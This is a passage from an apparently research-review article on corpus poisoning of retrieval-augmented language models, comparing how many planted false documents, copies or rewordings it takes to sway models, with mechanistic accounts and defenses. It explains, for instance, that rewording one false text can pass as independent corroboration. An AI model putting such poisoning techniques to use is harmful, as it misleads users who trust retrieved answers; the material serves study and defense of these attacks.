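One false passage produced the attacker's value only 13% of the time on average, even though the retriever found it and every answer in the one-passage runs cited it. Adding four more passages raised the rate by 6 points in one half and 16 in the other, so five passages still failed on most of the questions where one had failed. If each passage had had an independent chance of success, the average one-passage rate would have implied about 51% with five, roughly twice the rate that He measured.

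The increase is still unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 in a test for a rising trend across the three amounts). Displacement of genuine passages probably explains little of it, because the average answer cited about 3.5 genuine references with one false passage and about 7 with five, while the false share of all references rose from 22% to 42%. However, citations don't fully record what the model read, and five false passages must still have taken some of the 20 places. The graph could also carry a false claim into the context, so the number of passages may understate how often the claim appeared there.

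*TRIS* (2026), a study of a filter for planted documents, reports the strongest exception to the one-document view. In its tests without the filter, the system retrieved 50 texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, so a few false ones displaced very little. One planted document never produced the attacker's answer. Two did so on 47% of questions, three on 54%, four on 64% and five on 66%. If each document independently had only a few percent chance of working, two would succeed far less often than 47% of the time.

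Agreement between the two documents would explain that jump, but so would a second document that was much more effective than the one tested alone, or a failure to retrieve the lone document. In a smaller sample of 25 questions, success was 52% with six planted documents and 56% with twenty, so any consensus effect had levelled off well before false documents made up half the context.

### The experiment nobody has run

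An experiment that fixes the true documents and varies only the number of false ones would separate these explanations. In the bridge example, the town archive's page, the newspaper report and the national register would stay in the same places in every context, all giving 1931. The other five places would start with pages about unrelated bridges. The experimenter would then replace these one at a time with pages giving 1947, keeping the length of the context constant. Wang, Prasad and colleagues came close when they kept the true documents and added up to three false ones, but they did not test each false document separately against the same true ones.

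Those separate tests are essential. Suppose that, with the three true pages present, at least one of five false pages persuades the model by itself on 45% of questions. If adding pages only gives more chances that one of them will work, all five together should also succeed on about 45%. A rate of 70% would mean that, on at least 25% of all questions, the five pages together persuaded the model when none could alone. A rate below 45% would suggest that a suspicious page can stop a convincing one from working.

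Further runs could replace the five different pages with five copies of the most effective one. Since this would add no new page that might succeed on its own, any increase over a single copy would have to come from repetition. The scorer would need to count endorsements of the false answer rather than mentions of it, since the two counts differ most when a model reads both sides. The questions should also include some on which a single false page usually fails, because a page that succeeds nearly every time leaves little room to measure what the others add.

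## Whether models can tell copies from independent reports

Copies and independent reports should affect a sound reader differently, while a reader that mistakes repetition for support would treat them alike.

In practice, a model can judge whether reports are independent only from signs such as different wording, different outlets or a statement of where each report came from, and someone who plants documents can fake all of these. Metales and colleagues changed these signs one at a time. The four models they tested responded so differently that we can't say all of them can tell copies from independent reports, or that none can.

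### One report, three copies and three wordings

The test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as where a person was born. Each report was one sentence preceded by the name of an invented outlet. The model was prompted to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False. In most conditions every outlet ran the same sentence, but in one condition three outlets each worded the claim differently. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted.

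| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies among seven unrelated reports | 40% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The two small models accepted far more claims after three copies than after one report. Llama 3.2 accepted 52 claims that it had rejected after one report, and phi4 accepted 55. Neither model rejected a claim after three copies that it had accepted after one report. Some increase is defensible, because three editors who print a story have each judged it fit to print. But their judgment is weak evidence when the model has no information about the outlets, and it can hardly justify a rise in acceptance from 21% to 90%.

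Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could raise that rate by at most seven percentage points. This matches the third explanation, in which one false document is enough to persuade the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks most like a sound reader. When given three copies of a report instead of one, it accepted 22 claims it had not accepted before and rejected 12 it had, a difference that could be due to chance. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted all 80 claims, 19 more than with three copies, which is clearly not due to chance.

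However, forcing a choice between True and False hides part of the effect. When Metales and colleagues also allowed the answer "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11% of the claims true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings. It answered "Unsure" to the rest. So copies did persuade it, roughly half as much as rewordings did. With the same three options, phi4 called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies.

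Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to treat different wording as a sign of independent reporting. That rule is sensible for whole articles, since two reporters rarely write the same sentences. But one person can state a birthplace in three different ways, so an attacker can satisfy the rule by rewording a single text.

Llama 3.2 did the opposite and accepted twice as many claims after copies as after rewordings. Neither sound reasoning nor simply counting claims would produce this result. The prompt may explain it, because the claim to be judged used the same sentence as the copies, while at most one of the three reworded reports could match it word for word. Llama 3.2's answers may therefore have depended on matching wording as much as on the evidence in the reports.

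The models accepted claims that contradicted well-known facts much less often. Three copies raised acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while three different wordings raised it to 25% for phi4 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results were similar for genuine updates to known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of them without reports, 11% after three copies and 41% after three different wordings, so copies alone rarely persuaded it, whether the claim was true or false.

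### One outlet or three

The three copies in the main test came from three outlets, so the number of copies and the number of named sources rose together. To separate the two, Metales and colleagues attributed all three copies to one outlet. Llama 3.2 then accepted none of the 80 claims, fewer than it accepted after a single report. Its entire response to the three copies in the main test had therefore depended on their being attributed to different outlets.

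Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report, 62% when one outlet ran all three copies, and 90% when the copies came from three outlets. Repetition alone therefore added 41 percentage points, the clearest double counting in the experiment, and the additional outlet names added another 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no double counting, accepting 64% of the claims after a single report and 61% after three copies from one outlet.

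When the copies were attributed to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets, acceptance of the claims fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differently worded reports under the same three names still persuaded phi4 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, so the names alone did not cause the drop. Both models apparently discounted the claims because three rival agencies had published an identical sentence. If so, phi4 can detect copying in some circumstances, even though it usually treats copies as confirmation.

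### Why ten copies persuaded the small models less than three

Five copies of a claim persuaded Llama 3.2 and phi4 less than three did, and ten persuaded them less than five, so not every appearance of the claim added support.

Prompt length could explain the whole decline for Llama 3.2. Its acceptance fell to 40% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, which made the prompt as long as one with ten copies. With the same change, phi4 still accepted 93%.

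Part of phi4's decline comes from how Metales and colleagues scored its answers. Given five or ten reports, phi4 sometimes began to reason at length and reached the limit of 64 tokens (pieces of words) before giving a verdict. They counted these answers as rejections. Without them, phi4's acceptance rate with ten copies is 61% instead of 50%, still 29 percentage points below its rate with three.

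Suspicion of so many identical copies could plausibly explain the rest of the decline, and phi4's reaction to identical text from rival news agencies also suggests this. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted the same way and still accepted 85% of the claims with ten copies. A test with ten differently worded reports would help, because acceptance should not decline there if suspicion of identical text is the cause.

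The decline offers little protection to a system that retrieves five documents. With five copies, phi4 still accepted 78% of the false claims, nearly four times as many as after one report.

### Telling the model where the reports came from

Metales and colleagues next added information about where the reports came from. A note described them either as reprints of one news-agency story or, falsely, as independent. In another version, a table listed each outlet beside the same agency story number, with no explanation of the shared number.

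| Reports and added information | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, nothing added | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, note of independence | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three copies, note of shared origin | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, table of origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Ten copies, note of shared origin | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
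| Three wordings, nothing added | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three wordings, note of shared origin | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The note about shared origin made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. The table of origins worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it made no difference to phi4 either.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nothing once it read the note. If it had counted the three reprints as one report, it would have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did after a single report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It evidently treated the note as a warning about the claim, so a mistaken note would keep true news out of its answers.

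The True-or-False format exaggerates this effect as well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after a single report. Most of the fall from 64% to zero therefore reflects which answer the model chose when it had to pick True or False.

The false note saying the reports were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. This is mildly reassuring, because an attacker could write such a note. However, acceptance in phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was already too high to rise much. The result contrasts with the sycophancy experiments by Shapira and colleagues, in which a sentence saying that several independent sources agreed did influence newer models. Those experiments did not include identical reports that would contradict the sentence. Kawada and Kellis also found that a message's claimed origin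 affects how much weight it gets, even when nothing in the transcript authenticates the claim.

Statements about origin can also make a model discount reports that are not copies. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models combine restated evidence from several agents, measured against the exact probabilities for independent sensors. According to Shao and colleagues, the results depended on the model and the setting, and statements about sources could reduce the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. That loss is small, since a reduction of 0.12 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.65 to 0.62. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rejection of true claims is a far larger error in the same direction.

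### Conflicting results on repetition from one source

Three copies from one outlet made no difference to Llama 3.2, but Schuster and colleagues got a different result when they showed models two conflicting tables. Repeating a table under one user's name had almost as much effect as repeating it under two users' names.

A third experiment, by Zhang and colleagues in *What Counts as Evidence?*, makes the comparison more informative by changing one thing at a time. First, one messenger passes on a recorded observation, such as a photograph or a log entry. Next, the same messenger repeats it. Then a second messenger passes on the same observation in place of the repeat. Finally, the second messenger passes on a separate observation instead. The prompt gives every observation an identifier.

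The table below shows the changes in all three experiments, in percentage points. For the conflicting tables, the figures are shifts in the 13 models' average preference. For the news reports, they are changes in the share of claims accepted when three copies replace one report. For the messengers, they are changes in the model's choice between two answers.

| Experiment and model | Same source repeats the text | Copies carry different names | Second report has its own observation |
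|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting tables, 13 open models | +30 | +4 | not tested |
| News reports, Llama 3.2 3B | −6 | +71 | not tested |
| News reports, phi4 | +41 | +28 | not tested |
| News reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3 | +15 | not tested |
| Messengers, GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| Messengers, GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| Messengers, Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Messengers, Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
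| Messengers, Qwen3.5-27B | +2 | +6 | +59 |
| Messengers, Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | +8 | +20 |

The results probably clash partly because the tasks differed. With the conflicting tables, the model had to choose between two equally plausible values. Nothing contradicted the news reports, so the model had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and a model acting as a fact-checker may well answer True only after a second outlet reports the same claim.

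A second anonymous social media user adds little to the first, but a second newspaper normally has its own editors, so the four points that Schuster and colleagues measured for a second user may understate the effect of a second newspaper. Their tables also repeated several facts about the subject, while a news report repeated one sentence.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. Schuster and colleagues recorded changes in probability, while Metales and colleagues counted verdicts. If three copies from one outlet had raised Llama 3.2's probability of answering True from 0.1 to 0.4, its verdict would have stayed the same. The difference in sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because the number of True verdicts went down.

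Differences between models must account for the rest. In the same test with the same sentences, repetition by one outlet raised phi4's acceptance by 41 points and lowered Llama 3.2's by six. Shifts in the messengers experiment ranged from 17 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 23 points in the opposite direction for GPT-6 Sol. No general statement about the value of a second name holds across all three experiments. Running the same models through each experiment would show how much the task contributes.

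The last column gives the best evidence that newer models can tell independent reports from copies. Zhang and colleagues obtained usable estimates for eleven models in this part of their study, and all eleven responded to the separate observation. In ten of them, this response was larger than the combined effect of the repeat and the second messenger. In Claude Opus 4.7, the combined effect was as large as the response to the separate observation.

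The models' response also depends on how the evidence is arranged. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B hardly reacted to separate origins in the study's main design, but they moved by 42 and 20 points when the evidence was arranged differently.

All these models were given the identifiers, so the results, like those of Shao and colleagues, do not show that a model can infer an unstated origin from five web pages.

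### Recognising a shared origin without using it

A model that can identify when two reports share an origin may still fail to use that information. When Zhang and colleagues asked which observation each message was based on, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B answered correctly every time. Yet the models differed greatly in how much a separate observation changed their choices.

Instructions changed how strongly three Qwen models with 9 to 27 billion parameters responded to a separate observation. Restating the relevant facts in prose just before the question weakened the response by 14 to 21 points. Arranging the same facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them made the response stronger than it was with the original prompt. The rule, which included not counting reports of the same evidence as independent, contributed 19 to 22 points by changing how much the models used facts they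 already had.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues found a similar gap with real medical publications in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026). One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and later analyses of the same patients. These papers are not copies in the ordinary sense, because their titles, dates and findings differ, but they are not independent tests of a treatment.

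One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug used to prevent migraine. The model first read the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In one task, it then saw a later analysis of STRIVE beside the report of a different trial, ARISE, and had to pick the independent one. In a separate task, it saw only one of these two papers and had to judge the combined evidence, including whether the new paper counted as independent corroboration.

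GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 30 calls across three such cases, one each on migraine, asthma and kidney disease. In the other task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 calls. But it never reported new evidence in the 45 calls, across nine cases, where the added text was an exact repeat or there was nothing new.

This matches the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which treated identical sentences with caution but accepted every claim after three rewordings. Both models appear to discount text they have already seen, but not new text from a source they have already seen. They would therefore probably not discount five different documents written by one attacker.

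The gap is somewhat less surprising because the second task is harder. In the first, the model sees both candidates together and is asked to look for independence. In the second, it sees one new paper and has to check the paper's origin without being asked. But an ordinary RAG system also has to do this unprompted, because a user who asks whether a drug works does not ask which papers share a trial.

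The evidence is narrow. The 15 calls repeat three inputs five times each, so they cover only three cases. The researchers also measured a single yes-or-no field in the model's output, which a model could get wrong without becoming overconfident in the treatment. Among the smaller models, Qwen3-4B showed the same gap in two cases and Ministral-3-8B in one. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B did not reliably recognise the independent trial in the first place.

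In two later cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers and told the models to combine papers by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four out of five calls to none in both cases, and it continued to credit the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error in every call. Stating where reports come from and how to use that information can therefore correct a capable model, but it may not affect a weaker one, just as the note about reprints did not affect phi4.

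### Agents that agree because they read the same posts

Some systems have several language model agents read sources and report on them, then accept the conclusion that most of the agents reach. The reports are worded differently and come from separate runs, so they look independent even when they all rest on the same documents.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, they assembled a feed of truthful posts that together suggested the claim, though no single post established it. They ran a model on the same feed five separate times. In each run, the model reported its conclusions and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

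Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. Acceptance averaged 74.4% for the proprietary models and 70.3% for the open ones. It stayed above 50% both when Hu and colleagues took the majority verdict of the five runs and when another model reviewed the five reports together with the original feed.

A majority vote was unlikely to help here, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make. If each run independently accepted a rumour with probability 0.744, at least three of five would accept it 89% of the time. Real runs on the same feed are not independent, so the vote mostly reflects a judgement they share. Similarly, in the *TriShieldRAG* test, models from three vendors were given the same poisoned documents and gave the same wrong answer.

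The reviewing model did not always side with the majority of runs. When three of five runs accepted an unsupported number of hostages in a Sydney siege, the reviewer agreed with them. But it rejected a claim about the religion of the suspect in an Ottawa shooting, which four of five runs had accepted.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the shared feed, because all five runs also used the same model and no group of agents read different posts. It is also unclear whether the five reports influenced the reviewer, which had read the same misleading feed. Giving one reviewer only the feed and another the feed with the reports would show whether the agents' agreement influenced the reviewer beyond the effect of the feed.

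## How repeated claims may act inside the model

Researchers who studied repeated claims mostly compared the documents a model read with the answers it gave, without examining the calculations in between. Their results therefore can't show why a second copy of a claim changes an answer. There are at least three possible explanations. The model may copy answer words from the context, and be more likely to copy a word that appears more often. It may have learned from its training text that widely stated claims tend to be true. Or, if it reasons in writing before it answers, it may count the documents on each side.

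| Mechanism | Copies from one named source | Rewordings | Effect when the model answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by attention | Add influence | Add influence if the model matches meanings as well as words | Remains |
| Learned rule about widely stated claims | Add little | Add more than copies, if they look like separate reports | Remains |
| Counting during written reasoning | Add influence if the model counts documents, none if it counts sources | Same as copies | Disappears |

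More than one of these mechanisms may operate at once. Training also produces the parts of the model that copy words, so copying could be how a model applies a learned rule.

### Attention and a toy calculation

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of one) that it reads, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Attention is the step in which one position in the text takes in information from earlier positions, and each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. A head gives every earlier position i a score s_i for how well it matches what the current position needs, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

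weight of position i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

An attention head multiplies the information at each position by that position's weight and adds up the results. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) defines the total attention on a word as the sum of the weights everywhere it appears. Repetition can affect this total, because a year that appears in three documents adds three weights to the sum.

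As a toy calculation, suppose a model is about to write the year the Veldmoor Bridge opened. One document gives 1931 and n documents give 1947. If an attention head attends only to these years and gives each mention the same score, 1947 receives n/(n + 1) of the attention.

| Documents giving 1931 | Documents giving 1947 | Attention on 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 |

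The calculation does not depend on whether a claim is true or where it came from, so five copies from one website would have the same effect as five separate reports. The gains also shrink, from 25 percentage points when going from one false document to three, to only 8 when going from three to five.

The assumption that all mentions score equally is the weakest one. If the true mention scores higher than each of the n false ones by d, the share on 1947 becomes n/(n + e^d), so an advantage of about 1.1 is enough for one true mention to match three false ones. A page that closely fits the question might have such an advantage.

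Attention heads in real models discriminate between mentions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes 16 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Simple rules for selecting the occurrence, such as taking the longest run of matching text, improved the model's predictions only 53% to 60% as much as the heads did. When the heads selected a different occurrence from such a rule and were right, the one they selected usually shared no preceding token with the current text and was usually not the most recent.

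The number of documents can nevertheless change what attention passes on. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports measurements of one layer's attention output as the context grew from 500 documents to far more. The part that came from documents other than the correct one rose from 0.28 to 0.87 of the output vector's length. Those documents did not agree with one another, so this is evidence of dilution, not of a consensus effect.

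### Heads that copy words and heads that copy meanings

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known copying mechanism, the induction head. A head in an earlier layer records which token came before each token. The induction head uses this information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the tokens that followed them more likely. If a model has just written that the bridge "opened in", such a head would attend to the years that came after those words in the documents.

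In theory, this mechanism can compute frequencies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes how two attention steps can calculate how often each token followed the current one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can weight every earlier passage by its overlap with the current text and add up the predictions. Attention to the token that marks the start of the text can add a constant to each count, which moves the shares closer to equal. With a constant of one for each year, the shares in the toy calculation would be 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Both papers study the statistics of token sequences, and neither tested retrieved documents that disagree.

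If weight depends on overlap, exact copies should have more influence than rewordings. Llama 3.2 3B behaved that way with the news reports about invented people, but rewordings had more influence on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second kind of attention head may help explain why rewordings have any influence.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for two kinds of attention head that help copy repeated text in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers took a head's output from a run on repeated text, inserted it into a run without the repetition, and measured how much it raised the probability of the text to be copied. Some heads promoted only the next token, while others promoted later tokens of a multi-token word, which suggests that they carried the word as a whole. Feucht and colleagues call the second group concept induction heads.

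They then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with average values. Without the token heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and supply synonyms. Disabling the concept heads made the models worse at translation and synonyms, but they could still copy text exactly. The separation was less clear in Pythia. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B wrote a close paraphrase when it was supposed to copy a sentence.

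Concept heads could let a reworded document reinforce the same answer as the original. This is an extrapolation, because Feucht and colleagues studied how models copy words and names and did not test whether the heads combine whole claims from several documents. Token heads might often be enough, since a reworded page about the bridge would still contain "1947".

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers copy a name when a prompt mentions it and asks for it back. The model could recover the name when it was allowed to attend to it only in a group of layers from the second half, but never when the group came from the first half. Blocking attention in the second half caused most of the failures, especially just past the midpoint and near the end.

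They also stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, but still let the position that produces the answer attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". The sentence around a fact therefore affects how well the model copies it, which is another reason to doubt that the same date would receive equal scores in five different documents.

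Exact repetition has its own measurable effect inside a model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters as they fell into loops. The probability of continuing the loop rose with each cycle. When the prompt already contained the sequence twice, the rise was steepest in the first few cycles. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these prompts also activated attention heads that favoured breaking the loop, and the number and strength of these heads grew with each cycle. Such opposition might help explain why phi4 accepted a claim less readily after ten copies than after three, but loops in a model's own output are very different from ten attributed news reports.

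### Recalled answers against copied ones

A copied answer also has to compete with the model's prior. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) traced how Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B produce answers from a passage and from memory. They edited short passages so that, for instance, Seattle's Space Needle stood in New York. They then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from a run on an unrelated passage and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Disrupting about 10 heads removed an answer from the passage, while removing an answer from memory required disrupting more than 30. The two groups of heads overlapped little.

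One of the heads attended mostly to the answer words in the passage, and heads of this kind did so even when the model answered from memory. High attention to a false date therefore does not guarantee that the model will answer with it. For the same reason, the attention shares in the toy calculation are not answer probabilities.

Whether an attention head favours recall or copying can depend on the kind of passage. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in a small Gemma model that was answering questions about capital cities. For two of the four heads with the largest effects, the effect reversed when a coherent paragraph, rather than a single altered sentence, supported the false answer. The effects of disabling several heads also did not add up. With the coherent paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03.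 Disabling the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. If heads interact this much over one passage, we can't predict their response to five by multiplying the effect of one.

Some attention heads work against copying. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reported that certain heads in Pythia and GPT-2 models promoted the remembered capital of a country and others promoted a false capital in the prompt. To test whether the first group detected falsehoods, Campregher, Chen and colleagues strengthened the attention of such heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B (*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, 2025). A moderate increase produced more true answers when the prompt contained a falsehood. But the heads also suppressed true answers when the prompt stated the truth,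 so they hold back copying in general. Such heads would weaken the influence of agreeing documents, whether right or wrong.

A claim can also affect an answer without the model copying its words. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes one group of heads that carried a user's stated opinion and a later group that retrieved the answer. When the prompt included a misleading opinion, the later heads retrieved the option it favoured. Each prompt contained only one opinion, so it is unknown whether several would redirect these heads more strongly.

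### Looking inside while documents conflict

Two studies come closer to retrieval because their models read several conflicting documents. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B contained a readable signal of whether the context contained a conflict. That signal did not lead to balanced use of the documents. When Llama summarised an average of about three documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary.

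Yang and colleagues then shifted the models' internal states towards the average of the states that each document produced alone. The shift made summaries more balanced and improved accuracy on questions with one right answer. These results are causal evidence that document order matters, but the researchers did not vary how many documents agreed.

Normally, the tokens of each retrieved document can attend to the documents before it, so one document can change how the model represents the next. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) blocked this attention between documents during attacks with planted documents, but let the question and the answer attend to all of them. They tested Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with five or ten retrieved documents.

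The attack success rate fell substantially, so part of the damage from false documents seems to come from their interaction with other documents. But the block also helped when only one document was false, so the result is not specific to agreement. The models had also not been trained with attention blocked, and their accuracy without an attack fell until the researchers briefly trained them that way. The tally in the toy calculation could still work under the block, because the position that produces the answer could attend to every copy of the claim.

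No study covered here intervened inside a model while varying the number of agreeing passages and keeping the opposing ones fixed. A method from *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) would suit that test. The paper examined whether certain attention heads copied a repeated name or only registered that a name had occurred twice. It replaced the internal information at the name's first mention with that of another name and left the second mention unchanged. A head that only tracks repetition should be unaffected, while a head that copies should promote the substitute. The heads examined had the properties of copiers.

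Suppose five passages date the bridge to 1947. An experimenter could make the same replacement at one mention of the year, then two, and so on up to five, using information from an unrelated year. If the probability of 1947 fell gradually, that would support the idea that the model tallies mentions. If the probability hardly moved until the fifth replacement, a single mention would be enough to sustain the answer.

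### A rule learned from training text

A model trained to predict text could benefit from learning which claims appear in many documents, since those claims are likely to appear again. If they are also more often true, a sensitivity to agreement would be useful, and that sensitivity should then also depend on who makes the claims.

*Formality is Favored* (2024) gives evidence that training can create such preferences. It describes models trained on conflicting claims from artificial sources, which differed in how often they agreed with the rest of the training text. As the paper hypothesised, the models favoured the kinds of source whose claims were usually consistent with other data. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed that models recognise groups of truthful writers by shared features such as formality and consistency with known facts.

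However, training may reward more than frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that correct answers follow a rule the model can learn, whereas unsystematic errors are hard to predict. In its training text, each problem appeared once with a correct answer and once with a corrupted one, so frequency alone gave no reason to prefer either. Correct answers would lose this advantage over false ones that followed a consistent rule of their own. By analogy, five planted documents that tell a consistent story might be more persuasive than honest documents with scattered errors, but this would need to be tested with documents in the context.

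All three works concern what a model learns during training, so none shows that a model applies such a rule to retrieved documents. The behavioural evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour fits the rule fairly well, since copies from one outlet had no clear effect and different wordings had a large one. Phi4 was influenced by one outlet's repeated sentence, which simple copying explains better. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition with additional training, but that result fits either explanation, because training can change copying heads too.

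The way the effect grows with repetition also doesn't show whether the model has learned a rule that allows for shared sources. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the evidence from N examples in a prompt grows in proportion to N^(1−α), with later examples adding less than earlier ones. If α were 0.5, five examples would count 2.2 times as much as one. Such a rule would produce diminishing returns like these, but the toy calculation produces them too.

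### Counting in written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might write that four documents give 1947 and one gives 1931, then answer 1947. Written reasoning cannot explain the consensus effect in general, because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested followed the repeated table without it. It could still strengthen the effect in models that use it, or weaken the effect if they count sources instead of documents.

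A written count might also be wrong. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters failed to count the words in a list that repeated a single word. One suspected cause, attention collapsing onto a few positions, can't explain the error, because attention was spread about as widely when the models failed as when they succeeded at a similar task.

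Even a correct count may not have the same influence as the documents it summarises. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open models on either a series of outcomes or a summary of them, measuring each prediction separately from the amount of new evidence needed to change it. When the prompt just stated a rate, the weight of that rate depended heavily on the question that followed. With one question, no new evidence changed the prediction, while with another, the stated rate carried as much weight as 54 observations. If a model reasons that most documents support 1947, that conclusion might fix the answer more firmly than the documents themselves would.

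Experimenters could test the counting explanation by changing "four" to "two" in the model's written reasoning and letting it continue. If the answer stayed the same, the count probably did not produce it.

### Why removing one document can hide its influence

Removing a document to see whether the answer changes does not reliably measure its influence when another document makes the same claim. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three contributors that supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one contributor loses no points, so each scores zero even though together they supplied all 14. The Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the group could assemble, gives each one 14/3, or about 4.7.

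In *One Fact, Many Places* (October 2026), Yuan, Yao and colleagues measured the size of this problem. They gave four models six pages from a long document in which the fact needed to answer a question appeared in more than one place. The researchers took questions the models had answered correctly and hid first the place the benchmark listed as the source, then every place they had found the fact.

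| Model | Still correct with the listed source hidden | Still correct with every known instance hidden | Correct with only the source hidden, wrong with all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

The last column is the share of correct answers for which removing one source would wrongly suggest that the answer did not depend on the fact. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but hiding random areas of the same size changed far fewer answers. Removing every known instance of the fact left some answers unchanged because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo, so the true share is probably somewhat larger.

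Yuan and colleagues also tried a method that removes many random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's influence. When the fact had copies, the listed source received about a third of the credit it would have received alone, and the source and the copies together received about as much as a single source normally does. Neither method can identify which copy the model used. Ross and colleagues cite work by Jain and Vedam in which duplicating a retrieved passage left accuracy unchanged but shifted the credit for the answer.

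A partial remedy is to group documents that make the same claim. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) describes a system that does this before removing any evidence. Removing a group shows whether an answer depends on the shared claim, but not whether the model needed several documents to accept it.

Suppose three pages falsely date a bridge to 1947, one page dates it to 1931, and the model answers 1947. Any one of the false pages may be enough to produce that answer, or the model may need at least two. Removing only some of the false pages can distinguish these cases. With one false page left, the model would still answer 1947 in the first case but not in the second.

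| False pages left, with the true page kept | Answer if one is enough | Answer if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1947 | 1947 |
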